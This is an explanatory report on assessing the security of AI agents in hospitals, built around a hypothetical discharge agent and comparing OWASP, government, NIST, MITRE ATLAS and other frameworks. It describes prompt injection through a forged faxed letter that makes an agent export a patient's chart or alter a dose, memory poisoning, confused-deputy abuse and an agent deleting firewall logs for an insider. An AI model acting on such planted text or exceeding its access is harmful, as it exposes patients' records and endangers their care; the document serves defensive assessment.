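# Security assessment of AI agents in healthcare: how the frameworks work and what hospitals should validate before deployment

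## What an AI agent in a hospital can read, remember and do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) chooses and carries out steps towards a goal using software tools. In a hospital, these tools might search a patient's record, fetch a guideline, send a message or draft a medication order. Security assessors work out who could misuse the agent, how, and with what effect, then judge whether the hospital's controls are good enough to let it near clinical systems. Agents pose a new problem for hospitals because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads may therefore influence what it does, an attack called prompt injection.

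### The parts of an agent

Six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe the usual design of an AI agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. A central language model is connected to external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning routine. The agent also has privileges, which determine the systems it is allowed to access.

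The model only produces text, so it cannot open a chart itself. When it needs something from a chart, it writes a structured request, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. The hospital or the vendor initially steers the model with text instructions that describe the job, the expected format and the things the agent must leave alone.

Tools connect the model to the hospital's software. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on physicians' work in an electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main software for patient records, orders and results. The agents reached the EHR through the same standard interface that commercial vendors support. They used search tools to read the problem list, laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes and existing orders, and create tools to write new medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages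 to patients. They made an average of 27 tool calls per task.

Those calls happen in a loop. At each turn, the model receives the task and the history so far, then outputs one or more tool calls. The surrounding software runs them, adds the results to the history and sends it back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. So whatever a tool returns at step five, including the full text of a clinical note, is part of the model's input at step six.

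An agent can also search a store of documents, such as the hospital's guidelines, and add the relevant passages to the model's input. Engineers often call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Memory lets an agent keep information for longer. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of healthcare agents, separates short-term memory, which holds only the current conversation, from long-term stores, which keep information such as past consultations. A controller, either learned or written as rules, decides what to save and when to retrieve it. With long-term memory, an agent can refer to last month's results or a changing care plan without anyone typing them in again. But a mistaken or planted sentence saved in one session can also turn up in another.

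The last part, the account the agent uses to reach the EHR, is easy to overlook because it is not AI. It may be a clinician's own login or an account that the hospital created for the agent. The EHR checks only what that account is allowed to do. If an agent is instructed to read one patient's chart but its account can open every chart in the hospital, the EHR will not stop it from opening the others. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organisations and companies, advises the government on threats to the sector. Its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) treats agents' accounts, keys and access tokens as "non-human identities" that need their own inventory. The guide rules out shared human accounts and requires the audit trail to attribute each action both to the AI system and to the person who authorised its operation.

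### A discharge agent at work

Suppose a hospital runs an agent that prepares discharges from a medical ward. Each of the agent's functions has a counterpart in the systems above. A 78-year-old woman who came in with pneumonia can go home tomorrow. She also takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, for an irregular heartbeat. Her physician asks the agent to prepare the paperwork.

The agent first opens the referral letter, which her family doctor's practice faxed over and a clerk scanned into the record. The letter lists her medicines and mentions a rash after an antibiotic some years ago. The model reads the whole letter, which nobody at the hospital wrote. Next the agent searches the ward notes, current orders and blood results in her chart. The blood results show that her kidneys are working less well than they did in spring. Kidney function can affect the dose of an anticoagulant,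 so the agent retrieves the passage on dosing from the hospital's guideline library.

The agent then saves a note to its long-term memory that she needs a repeat kidney test in a week and that her daughter manages her tablets. It will read that note in a later session, perhaps when preparing a follow-up appointment. After saving the note, the agent drafts the discharge summary and proposes an order for a lower dose of the anticoagulant. Both remain pending until the physician reads them, changes a sentence and signs.

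Given the same letter, a chatbot would only have answered in text, leaving the physician to open the chart, find the guideline and enter the order. A fixed automation could have done some of the agent's work, but only by following steps a programmer had set in advance, such as copying the diagnosis and medication list into a template and saving the draft. Wording in a referral letter could make the draft wrong, but it could not make the script open a different record. The discharge agent looked up the dosing guideline because of something it had just read. An attacker would try to exploit this flexibility, which is also the reason to buy an agent.

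Real products fall at various points between these types. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent platform in a Japanese university hospital. It reports that the agents hospitals had deployed earlier each drafted one kind of document, such as an emergency discharge summary. On the LLENS platform, staff save "recipes" for new tasks and share them within a department or across the hospital, so its uses can grow without the developers' involvement. A security review done at launch would not cover the tasks staff add later.

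### Security, safety and clinical accuracy

People evaluating a hospital agent may be assessing its security, safety or clinical accuracy. Security concerns harm caused by an adversary, safety concerns harm from any cause, and clinical accuracy concerns whether the agent's medical content is correct. An attack that hurts a patient is therefore a failure of both security and safety, but many safety failures involve no attacker.

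A 2024 incident at an Ontario hospital was a failure of safety alone. A note-taking agent joined a physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*, Axios). *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of the case, adds that the invitation reached the agent through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months before, and that nobody had hacked or forged anything. A perfect transcript would have breached the patients' privacy just as badly.

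Accuracy can also fail on its own, as when the discharge agent makes a clinical error by getting the date of a scan wrong, but the physician corrects it before signing and no one is harmed.

These distinctions matter when a vendor presents test results, because results for one property are weak evidence about the others. PhysicianBench grades clinical work on tasks drawn from real consultations. Liu and colleagues tested twelve models on it in May 2026. The best, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks and succeeded in all three runs on only 28%. Stronger models have come out since, and scores will rise, but even a perfect score would only measure performance on records that no one had tampered with. Suppose the hospital gives the discharge agent a tool for sending messages, and a planted passage in the referral letter causes it to send the patient's chart to an outsider. The discharge summary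 could still be completely accurate, and a reviewer checking it for accuracy would pass it.

Attacks also follow a different pattern from errors. If an agent misreads one chart in a thousand, its mistakes fall on patients more or less at random, and a hospital can estimate the error rate from a sample. An attacker chooses which patient to target and when, and repeats whatever worked. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore asks hospitals to prepare for declining model performance and deliberate manipulation as separate kinds of incident, and warns that clinicians may not immediately notice manipulated output.

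### Decision authority and action capability

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide separates decision authority, meaning how much a system decides without human oversight, from action capability, meaning what the system can do. A system can have little of one and a lot of the other, so the discharge agent could still do harm even though a physician signs everything.

A program that decides by itself the order in which radiologists read the day's scans has considerable authority but no tools beyond that list. The discharge agent, by contrast, cannot finalise anything, but it reads charts, queries other systems and writes to a memory that later sessions will rely on. On the guide's five-level scale of autonomy, a Level 2 system, which supports human decisions, may be more dangerous with tools than a Level 3 system, which has partial autonomy, without them, because the consequences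 of its actions spread beyond the exchange between the system and its user.

In the discharge example, the physician reviewed only the summary and the order. By then the agent had already run its searches and saved its note, and the physician saw neither. If the agent had a messaging tool that needed no approval, its messages would also have gone out before the review. On a task with 27 tool calls, a signature at the end covers only the last one or two. The physician is also judging text that the agent wrote from sources a busy person may not reopen, so an error from the referral letter can look like a finding from the chart.

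The guide is right to say "may be", because a worklist program that moves an urgent scan to the bottom of the list can kill a patient without calling any tools. But a hospital that classifies its AI systems only by how much human oversight they have will rate the discharge agent as low-risk and will not check what its account can access.

The six cyber security agencies are much stricter. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. A patient's chart is sensitive data, so a hospital that followed the first half of that advice would not deploy the discharge agent.

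### How far hospitals have adopted agents

Hospitals are adopting agents anyway, though nobody has a firm count, and the best national figures cover AI in general. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 US hospitals to a survey that ran from April to October 2025. They found that 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces text, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was turning recorded consultations into draft notes, at 73%, while 34% generated discharge summaries and 26% had AI summarise charts when a patient moved to another care setting. The survey did not count agents separately. It shows that software in many hospitals already does the discharge agent's drafting, but not how much of that software chooses its own steps.

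Surveys that ask about AI agents report very different levels of adoption. In December 2025, HIT Consultant (2025) reported that KLAS, a firm that researches healthcare software, had found one organisation using agentic AI among those it interviewed. A Microsoft study from the same month, cited in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026), found that 3% of health system leaders had agents in active deployment and about three quarters were piloting or exploring them. In a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders that the company Imprivata published in September 2026, 28% had deployed agents, 44% were running pilots or proofs of concept, and another 21% expected to deploy within a year, according to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026).

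Some of that rise is surely real. Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*, reports that Abridge now offers an agent connected to patients' charts throughout its partner health systems. Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*, describes an agent that searches records by voice and enters bedside observations. Some of the rise probably comes from the ambiguity of the word "agent". Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health's Clinical AI Agent excels in EHR integration* covers KLAS interviews at 17 organisations, all of which used Oracle's "agent" to convert conversations into draft notes. A hospital leader with that product could truthfully answer either yes or no to a question about agents.

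*Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) contains the most widely repeated figure from Imprivata's survey. In it, 72% of respondents reported that AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval at least occasionally. A respondent could answer yes because of a single unapproved transcription app, so the figure does not measure how many hospitals have unapproved agents in the EHR. Imprivata, which sponsored the survey, also has an interest in the result because it sells identity and access management and has announced a product for managing the identities of AI agents in healthcare. An independent research firm, Vanson Bourne, ran the survey, which reduces the risk of biased sampling more than the risk of biased questions.

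Pennic reports that 86% of the leaders felt confident they could control what agents do, but only 17% thought their existing identity and access management systems would suffice without changes. Even if the figures are discounted, those two answers are hard to reconcile. Another 37% figure covers leaders who described their way of giving agents accounts and permissions as ad hoc or unapproved. A hospital in that group may not know which agents it has, let alone what their accounts can access. The Health Sector Coordinating Council would have it start with an inventory that records whether each AI system can call tools, take actions or interact with other agents.

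## What a security assessment framework contains

Once a hospital has listed its agents, it needs a way to assess them. Cyber security agencies, standards bodies, volunteer communities and consultancies all publish "frameworks" for this, but they use the word to mean four different things.

A threat catalogue describes ways an attack can happen, such as hiding instructions in a referral letter. A set of recommended controls lists what an organisation should put in place, such as a rule that the discharge agent may only message addresses inside the hospital. A test method specifies what testers try, under what conditions, and what counts as a failure. Testers might give the agent two hundred doctored letters and count how often it sends a record outside the hospital. A decision process determines who reads those results, who may accept the remaining risk, and whether the agent goes live.

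Most of the well-known documents list threats and controls but omit the other parts of a framework. This matters in procurement because a vendor who writes "assessed against the OWASP framework" may have read a list of ten risks, installed a filter for a few of them, or run thousands of attacks. Only the vendor who ran attacks has tested anything, and the hospital still has to decide how many successful attacks it would tolerate.

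### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, including "top ten" lists that security teams have long used as a baseline. In December 2025, it released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), which has the year 2026 in its title and was still the current edition at the start of December 2026.

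Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems with permission, helped review the list. The middle column below shortens the summaries in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The hospital examples are hypothetical.

| Entry | What happens | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goal or plan | A letter turns a discharge task into an export of the chart |
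| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe way | The agent places the same order forty times |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker exploits access that the agent inherited or received from someone else | A clerk has the agent open a chart that the clerk may not see |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a third-party tool, plug-in, agent or update | An update to a drug-lookup plug-in carries hostile code |
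| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or calls does something nobody intended | A script for tabulating blood results also runs an attacker's commands |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Someone corrupts stored information that the agent will read later | A false allergy saved in March changes an order in June |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents | A fake message from the pharmacy's agent confirms a dose |
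| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems | A wrong discharge date cancels transport, home care and follow-up |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems authoritative | A physician signs an order because the draft cites a guideline |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent drifts, or falls under an attacker's control, and acts outside its scope | The agent edits charts that have nothing to do with its task |

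The list took more than a year to develop and involved over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and vendors, according to OWASP's press release (2025). Its review board included people from the European Commission, the Alan Turing Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many contributing companies sell products that address the risks on the list. This is normal in security, where vendors see many of the attacks, but it gives some contributors a reason to want a category included.

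In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario connect the entries to real events. For goal hijack, they cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. They write that the entries "are not theoretical risks", but they name incidents for only six of the ten, and none for identity abuse, forged messages between agents, cascading failures or exploited human trust. Those four risks may well be common, but the leaders' account gives hospitals less evidence about them.

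The entries also include mitigations. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights input checks, human oversight and "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. Least agency goes further than least privilege, the older rule that a program gets only the access it needs. For example, two discharge agents could have the same access to charts, but one might follow a set order of steps while the other plans its own, giving it more autonomy. The list supplies threats and controls, but a hospital has to devise its own tests and make its own decisions.

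### OWASP's list for language-model applications

OWASP keeps a separate list for any application built around a language model, whether or not it acts on its own. The list first appeared in 2023, and its third version came out in August 2026. The first six risks, in the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (too much freedom or power to act), supply chain risks, poisoning of data and models, and unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources). The other four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the data stores used for retrieval, and improper handling of the model's output.

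The two lists overlap. For example, a referral letter with planted instructions is prompt injection on the language-model list and goal hijack on the agentic one. The agentic list adds risks that can arise when a model has tools, memory and other agents to work with. OWASP (2026) maps the language-model risks to the agentic ones, to NIST's work and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A hospital can therefore start from either list, but one that deploys agents should use both.

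Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the new edition of the list kept all ten categories but moved eight of them and renamed one. Excessive agency, which means an agent has too much power, moved from sixth to third, and the code LLM06 now refers to runaway consumption. Health-sector guidance from April 2026 still uses the old numbering. A hospital that enters codes from both this guidance and a vendor's newer report in its risk register will match the wrong risks unless it records the edition beside each code.

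A hospital cannot read the ranks in the 2026 edition as frequencies, because the ranking still rests mainly on a vote among practitioners and so reflects what they fear most. OWASP also analysed real incidents for the first time, 7,714 of them according to the security vendor Invicti, whose *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP as writing that the vote and the data "parted ways" in places. Prompt injection came first again despite relatively few recorded incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted. The voters may be overrating it, or victims may rarely notice it, since an agent that leaks a patient's chart through a permitted tool leaves an ordinary log entry.

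### The six agencies' guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. They group risks by where the weakness lies in an organisation's arrangements, while OWASP groups them mostly by type of attack.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access, or from letting someone steal or imitate its identity. In the agencies' main example, an attacker uses a procurement agent as a "confused deputy", a trusted program through which someone can use permissions they lack. Design and configuration risks include unvetted components, poor separation between systems, and permissions checked only at start-up. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a harmful way, deceive, or follow an attacker's instructions. Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and outside services,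 through which one fault can spread. Accountability risks arise when no one can reconstruct what the agent did or establish who is responsible for it.

The categories overlap a good deal. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies classify this as a behaviour risk, but the agent could delete the logs only because someone had given it that permission. An assessor who treated the five categories as separate might fix the behaviour and leave the permission in place.

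The agencies organize their recommended practices by stage, from design through development and deployment to operation, and state who each part is for. The design practices are mainly for developers. A hospital that buys its agent is an operator, so deployment and operation concern it most, but it can use the earlier parts to draw up questions for the vendor. For deployment, the agencies recommend modelling threats first, then giving the agent little access and autonomy and adding more in stages. They also recommend configuring the agent to stop and call a person when it is unsure. For operation, they recommend continuous monitoring, regular attacks by testers, and human approval before high-impact actions. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

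The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the discharge agent. But they also recommend short-lived credentials for privileged actions and a combination of human and multi-agent approval for high-stakes ones, which would be pointless if agents never took such actions. They probably mean the advice as a default for organisations that have not yet built those controls. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. A hospital that goes beyond this default should at least record the decision and its reasons.

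The guidance is therefore mainly a set of controls, with a broad threat catalogue and one rough rule for deciding. It recommends testing but contains no test procedure. The agencies attribute this to the limits of existing evaluations, whose results can change after minor changes in wording and which only partly reproduce real conditions. In their view, this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

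### NIST, MITRE ATLAS, MAESTRO and AI TRiSM

NIST had published no finished standard for agent security by early December 2026, though several of its projects touch on the subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft open for comment from 9 November to 18 December, is the closest to a framework. It succeeds earlier NIST reports on attacks against machine learning and classifies each attack by when it occurs in the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on agentic systems and has a separate index of attacks on them. The draft is meant to give later standards a common language. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote it, also sat on OWASP's review board, so agreement between the two documents is not fully independent confirmation.

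NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as a possible precursor to guidance that could influence procurement and supervision. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. Searches for "AI" may miss some of this work because NIST's recent documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. The name of NIST's centre for the subject also changed, from CAISI early in the year to CAISSI by October.

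Hospitals can use NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework as their process. It organises the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats OWASP and NIST as complementary, with OWASP covering what to attack and NIST covering how to run and document the programme.

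MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, 2026). ATLAS separates tactics, the attacker's goals at a given moment, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. The November 2025 version had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). This makes ATLAS much more detailed than a list of ten entries and better suited to describing an attack that unfolds in steps.

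MAESTRO, published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is a method for finding threats. An assessor divides the system into seven layers, from the language model at the bottom to the environment at the top, where agents interact with users and other agents. The assessor lists the threats in each layer, then looks for attacks that cross between layers. This produces a list of threats specific to that system, which a general catalogue cannot provide, but the list does not show whether those threats would succeed.

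AI TRiSM (trust, risk and security management) is a framework from the research and advisory firm Gartner. It groups the functions an organisation needs, such as governance, protecting information and enforcing rules while the system runs. Gartner also uses it to sort the products on the market. A hospital might use it to find a function that nobody is responsible for. Describing a product as "aligned with TRiSM" does not mean it has passed a test.

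| Document | Threats | Controls | Test method | Decision process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Broad categories | Yes, by stage | Advice only | A default limit on tasks |
| NIST draft attack taxonomy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | General | General | Yes, but the user sets the tolerance |
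| MITRE ATLAS | Yes, in detail | Some | No | No |
| MAESTRO | A method for finding them | Some | No | No |
| AI TRiSM | No | Types of control | No | Partly, through governance |

### One forged letter, classified under each framework

Suppose someone faxes the hospital a letter made to look like it came from the family doctor's practice. Its text leads the discharge agent to send the patient's record to an outside address through a messaging tool that needs no approval.

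*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures involving AI agents, gives rules for assigning OWASP's agentic codes. Under those rules the letter is ASI01, because content from an attacker redirected the agent. It is also ASI02 if the agent's account had permission to send the message, since that code covers unsafe use of a legitimate tool within granted privileges. ASI09 does not apply, because no person relied on the agent's output and then took the harmful step. ASI10 is arguable, because its rule mentions harmful behaviour outside the agent's intended function, and exporting records is not part of preparing a discharge. An event can have several codes, so this need not be settled, but two hospitals could code the same event differently.

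Under ASI01, the assessor tests whether text in incoming documents can change what the agent does. Under ASI02, the assessor examines the messaging tool and who can receive its messages. A hospital that recorded only ASI01 might buy a filter for suspicious text and leave the messaging tool unchanged.

The event combines prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, all of which are on the 2026 language-model list. Excessive agency also raises the question, before any testing, of why an agent that drafts discharge papers can message outsiders at all.

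The six agencies cover prompt injection under behaviour risks. The agent's ability to send the record out is a privilege risk, and a log that shows only a trusted account doing permitted things is an accountability risk. The agencies recommend human approval for certain actions, including network egress, which is data leaving the organisation's network. An assessor would therefore check whether the export requires approval, reduce the account's access, and find out whether the logs link the export to the letter. Given the agencies' default limit, the assessor would also ask whether this task should have gone to an agent.

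NIST's draft adds a description of the attacker. In this case, the attack takes place while the system is in use and aims to breach privacy. The attacker can put one document in front of the agent and needs no account at the hospital. Testers have to decide before they start how much the attacker knows, because someone who has seen the agent's instructions and list of tools can write a far better forged letter than someone guessing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, does not help here because it defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to act, and the forged letter is an adversary's instruction.

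ATLAS describes the attack as a sequence of steps from indirect prompt injection (injection through content the agent reads while working) to exfiltration (copying data to the outside). The assessor can mark where the hospital could have noticed or stopped the attack, perhaps when the fax arrived or when the outgoing message named an unknown recipient. Using MAESTRO, the assessor would place the letter among the agent's data and the message among its tools, then examine the path between them. With TRiSM, the assessor asks which team was supposed to enforce rules on outgoing data while the agent ran, a job that many hospitals may not have assigned to any team.

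None of these classifications gives the probability that the letter would work, or tells the hospital whether to switch the agent off.

### Whether a completed checklist proves anything

Sceptics object that a vendor can complete any of these lists without making its product much safer, and the published evidence gives them considerable support. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) presents a test suite called ACE and compares it with 25 OWASP threat categories. ACE includes at least one attack from 11 of the categories and partly covers three more. The paper states that this shows only that a category is represented, and that untried variants are out of scope. A tick beside "prompt injection" could therefore mean that the vendor tested one attack or many.

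Coverage percentages don't measure how many attacks a security tool stops. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent reads and does. Its risk categories cover 80% of OWASP's 2025 language-model list, 60% of the agentic Top 10, and 47% of a longer OWASP catalogue of 17 agentic threats. A salesperson could truthfully quote any of these figures, but they count only the kinds of risk the guardrail's design takes into account.

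The lists are also incomplete. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that existing frameworks may miss attacks unique to agents. They name OWASP's 2025 language-model list and ATLAS in that warning but mention the agentic Top 10 only among further resources, so the warning applies less strongly to it. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's agentic work ranked first, with 65.3% coverage. That figure deserves some caution because a generative model drafted the threats, which experts then reviewed. It is also hard to reconcile with the abstract, according to which no framework achieved majority coverage of any single category.

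A checklist also goes out of date once the vendor changes the model or staff add tasks. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

Checklists are useful because shared categories let an outsider see what is missing. SingGuard-NSFA's table omits tampered components, messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents, and a buyer can quickly see this without understanding how the guardrail works. The categories ACE does not cover include attacks on retrieval indexes and identity systems, which matter for an agent that searches guidelines and logs in to the EHR. Shared categories can also expose gaps in research. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 studies that attacked working agents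 into one set of categories. The studies focused mainly on prompts, memory and tools, mostly with single agents, and offered less evidence on long-running attacks or attacks that exploit human trust. The paper includes only studies that released code, data or other materials, so other work may fill some of these gaps.

An empty row in a risk checklist shows a hospital where it has no evidence, but a tick is only as reliable as the test behind it, so the hospital has to ask for that test. The *Systematic Review* describes how to build one. For each listed risk, testers define in advance what counts as a violation, write starting attacks, and vary them by paraphrase, translation or disguise. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* is a commercial version that divides goal hijack into four controls and attaches pass-or-fail evaluations to controls. A hospital can ask a vendor to complete each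 of the ten agentic entries with the attacks tried, the version tested and the result, or to explain why the entry does not apply. A vendor that runs only one agent has a good reason to leave ASI07 (communication between agents) blank, but there is no comparable reason to omit ASI01 (goal hijack) for an agent that reads faxed letters.

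## How to build a threat model for a clinical agent

OWASP's ten entries are the same for every hospital, but a threat model is specific to one system. It describes what needs protecting, who might attack it, how, and with what effect. For the discharge agent, that means naming the fax line, the agent's EHR account, and the drug that a false entry could affect.

Threat catalogues, vulnerability lists and risk scores can all feed a threat model, but none can replace it. A threat catalogue such as ATLAS lists attacks that could happen somewhere, a vulnerability list records weaknesses found in a particular system, and a risk score reduces a judgement to a number or a grade. For example, *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a working fleet of healthcare agents, reports 12 access keys in one agent's start-up file. To judge the danger to patients, someone still has to work out what each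 key opens and who could get at the file.

The procedure below mostly follows the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which MITRE and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) wrote with funding from the US Food and Drug Administration. The playbook uses four questions from the security specialist Adam Shostack: what is the team building, how could it fail, how will the team respond to each threat, and was the analysis good enough? The playbook's examples are fictional devices, such as an ankle monitor that predicts strokes, but the questions apply equally well to an agent.

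### Assets

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start with assets rather than attacks, and warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as correctness. The discharge agent's assets include the privacy of every chart its account can open, the account's credentials, the agent's instructions, the guideline library and the long-term memory.

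The integrity of the clinical record should be listed as a separate asset. An altered dose in a discharge summary can be harder to notice than a leaked chart, which at least leaves an outgoing message that someone might spot. The summary still has the right patient's name, the usual layout and a plausible number, and the next doctor will rely on it to treat the patient. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) modelled the threats to an agent that writes medical reports and listed report integrity as an asset for this reason.

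Microsoft also suggests deciding at this stage what the system must never do. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) includes one such limit, that AI should recommend changes to medication or orders but not carry them out. The discharge agent meets this limit because its orders need a signature before they take effect. The hospital might add that the agent must never send a chart outside the hospital.

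### Data flows and trust boundaries

The next step is to draw a data flow diagram. MITRE and MDIC use five symbols, which represent outside parties, running programs, data stores, data flows and trust boundaries. The outside parties are the family doctor's practice, the patient and the supplier of the language model. The programs are the agent's control software, the model, the EHR and each tool. The data stores are the chart, the guideline library and the agent's memory. The referral letter travels from the fax machine to the clerk, then to the chart, the control software and the model. A draft order travels back to the chart, where the physician signs it.

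The team should draw the system as it runs, not as the design documents describe it. In the application Kearns studied, the database enforced access rules, as a diagram based on the design would have shown. But the software built the model's input from records copied to the user's side of the application, and a logged-in user could read and change that copy. The application also used a single conversation for all requests, so an injected request from one user could retrieve another patient's report. Attacks through this route succeeded in 59 of 100 trials. Kearns closed it by assembling the input on the server.

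A trust boundary marks a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source into a more trusted part of the system. MITRE and MDIC suggest drawing one wherever a control such as a login or firewall exists, and wherever data arrives from an outside party. They recommend drawing the boundary as a closed shape, because a single line can hide flows that go around it.

The discharge agent needs more than the obvious boundary at the fax machine. Once the clerk has scanned the letter, it sits in the chart beside the ward's own notes, and the agent may fetch both with the same tool. The team therefore needs another boundary around the software that assembles the model's input, which can still label the letter as outside text or leave it out. The team also needs a boundary between patients' charts. If the agent's account can open every chart, the diagram will show that no control enforces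 that boundary.

### Adversaries and attack paths

For each adversary, the team records what that person can write, what they can see, and how many attempts they get.

A patient can write to the hospital through its online portal, and some of that text may end up in the chart. Trying to manipulate the agent this way takes no technical skill, and the patient may be able to read the resulting notes to see whether it worked. A patient might do this to get a drug that the physician would not otherwise order. A relative who knows the patient's password can do the same.

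An outsider can fax a record that appears to come from a family doctor. The sender needs no account, but does need enough personal details for the clerk to file the record under the right patient. The sender usually cannot see what happens next.

Anyone using a staff account, whether an employee or someone with a stolen password, can write notes or instruct the agent directly. If the agent's account can open charts that the user's own login cannot, the user can reach those charts through the agent, which makes it a "confused deputy".

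A supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, can change the model or a tool for every patient at once. Kearns included the operator of a hostile tool server among the adversaries but did not test this adversary. His redesigned application let each agent call only named tools. This restriction would block a new tool but would not detect a change in what an approved tool does.

The team then traces each path from the first thing the adversary can influence to the asset. Baek and colleagues record separately the boundary an attack crosses, the component it affects and the security property it violates. The forged letter, for example, always enters by fax and affects the model's planning, but the attack violates confidentiality if the agent sends out the chart and integrity if it changes a dose. Blocking outgoing messages would stop the export but not the dose change, so the two paths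 need separate rows in the threat model.

### Consequences, controls and residual risk

The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks hospitals to record each threat's impact and its likelihood or exploitability. It also defines four impact levels for classifying a whole AI system, but these work poorly for single threats. For example, a wrong anticoagulant dose could be rated "medium" because it affects one patient and a clinician makes the final decision, "high" because the Council lists automated dosing recommendations as an example of that level, or "critical" because the patient might die. The worst credible outcome for the patient is a better basis for rating a threat.

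Risk managers have traditionally scored risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this gives false comfort in very large systems, where a one-in-a-million failure may occur thousands of times a day. A single hospital handles far less volume, but any likelihood figure it used would be a guess, because nobody knows how often people forge letters to hospital agents. Microsoft proposes prioritizing risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones.

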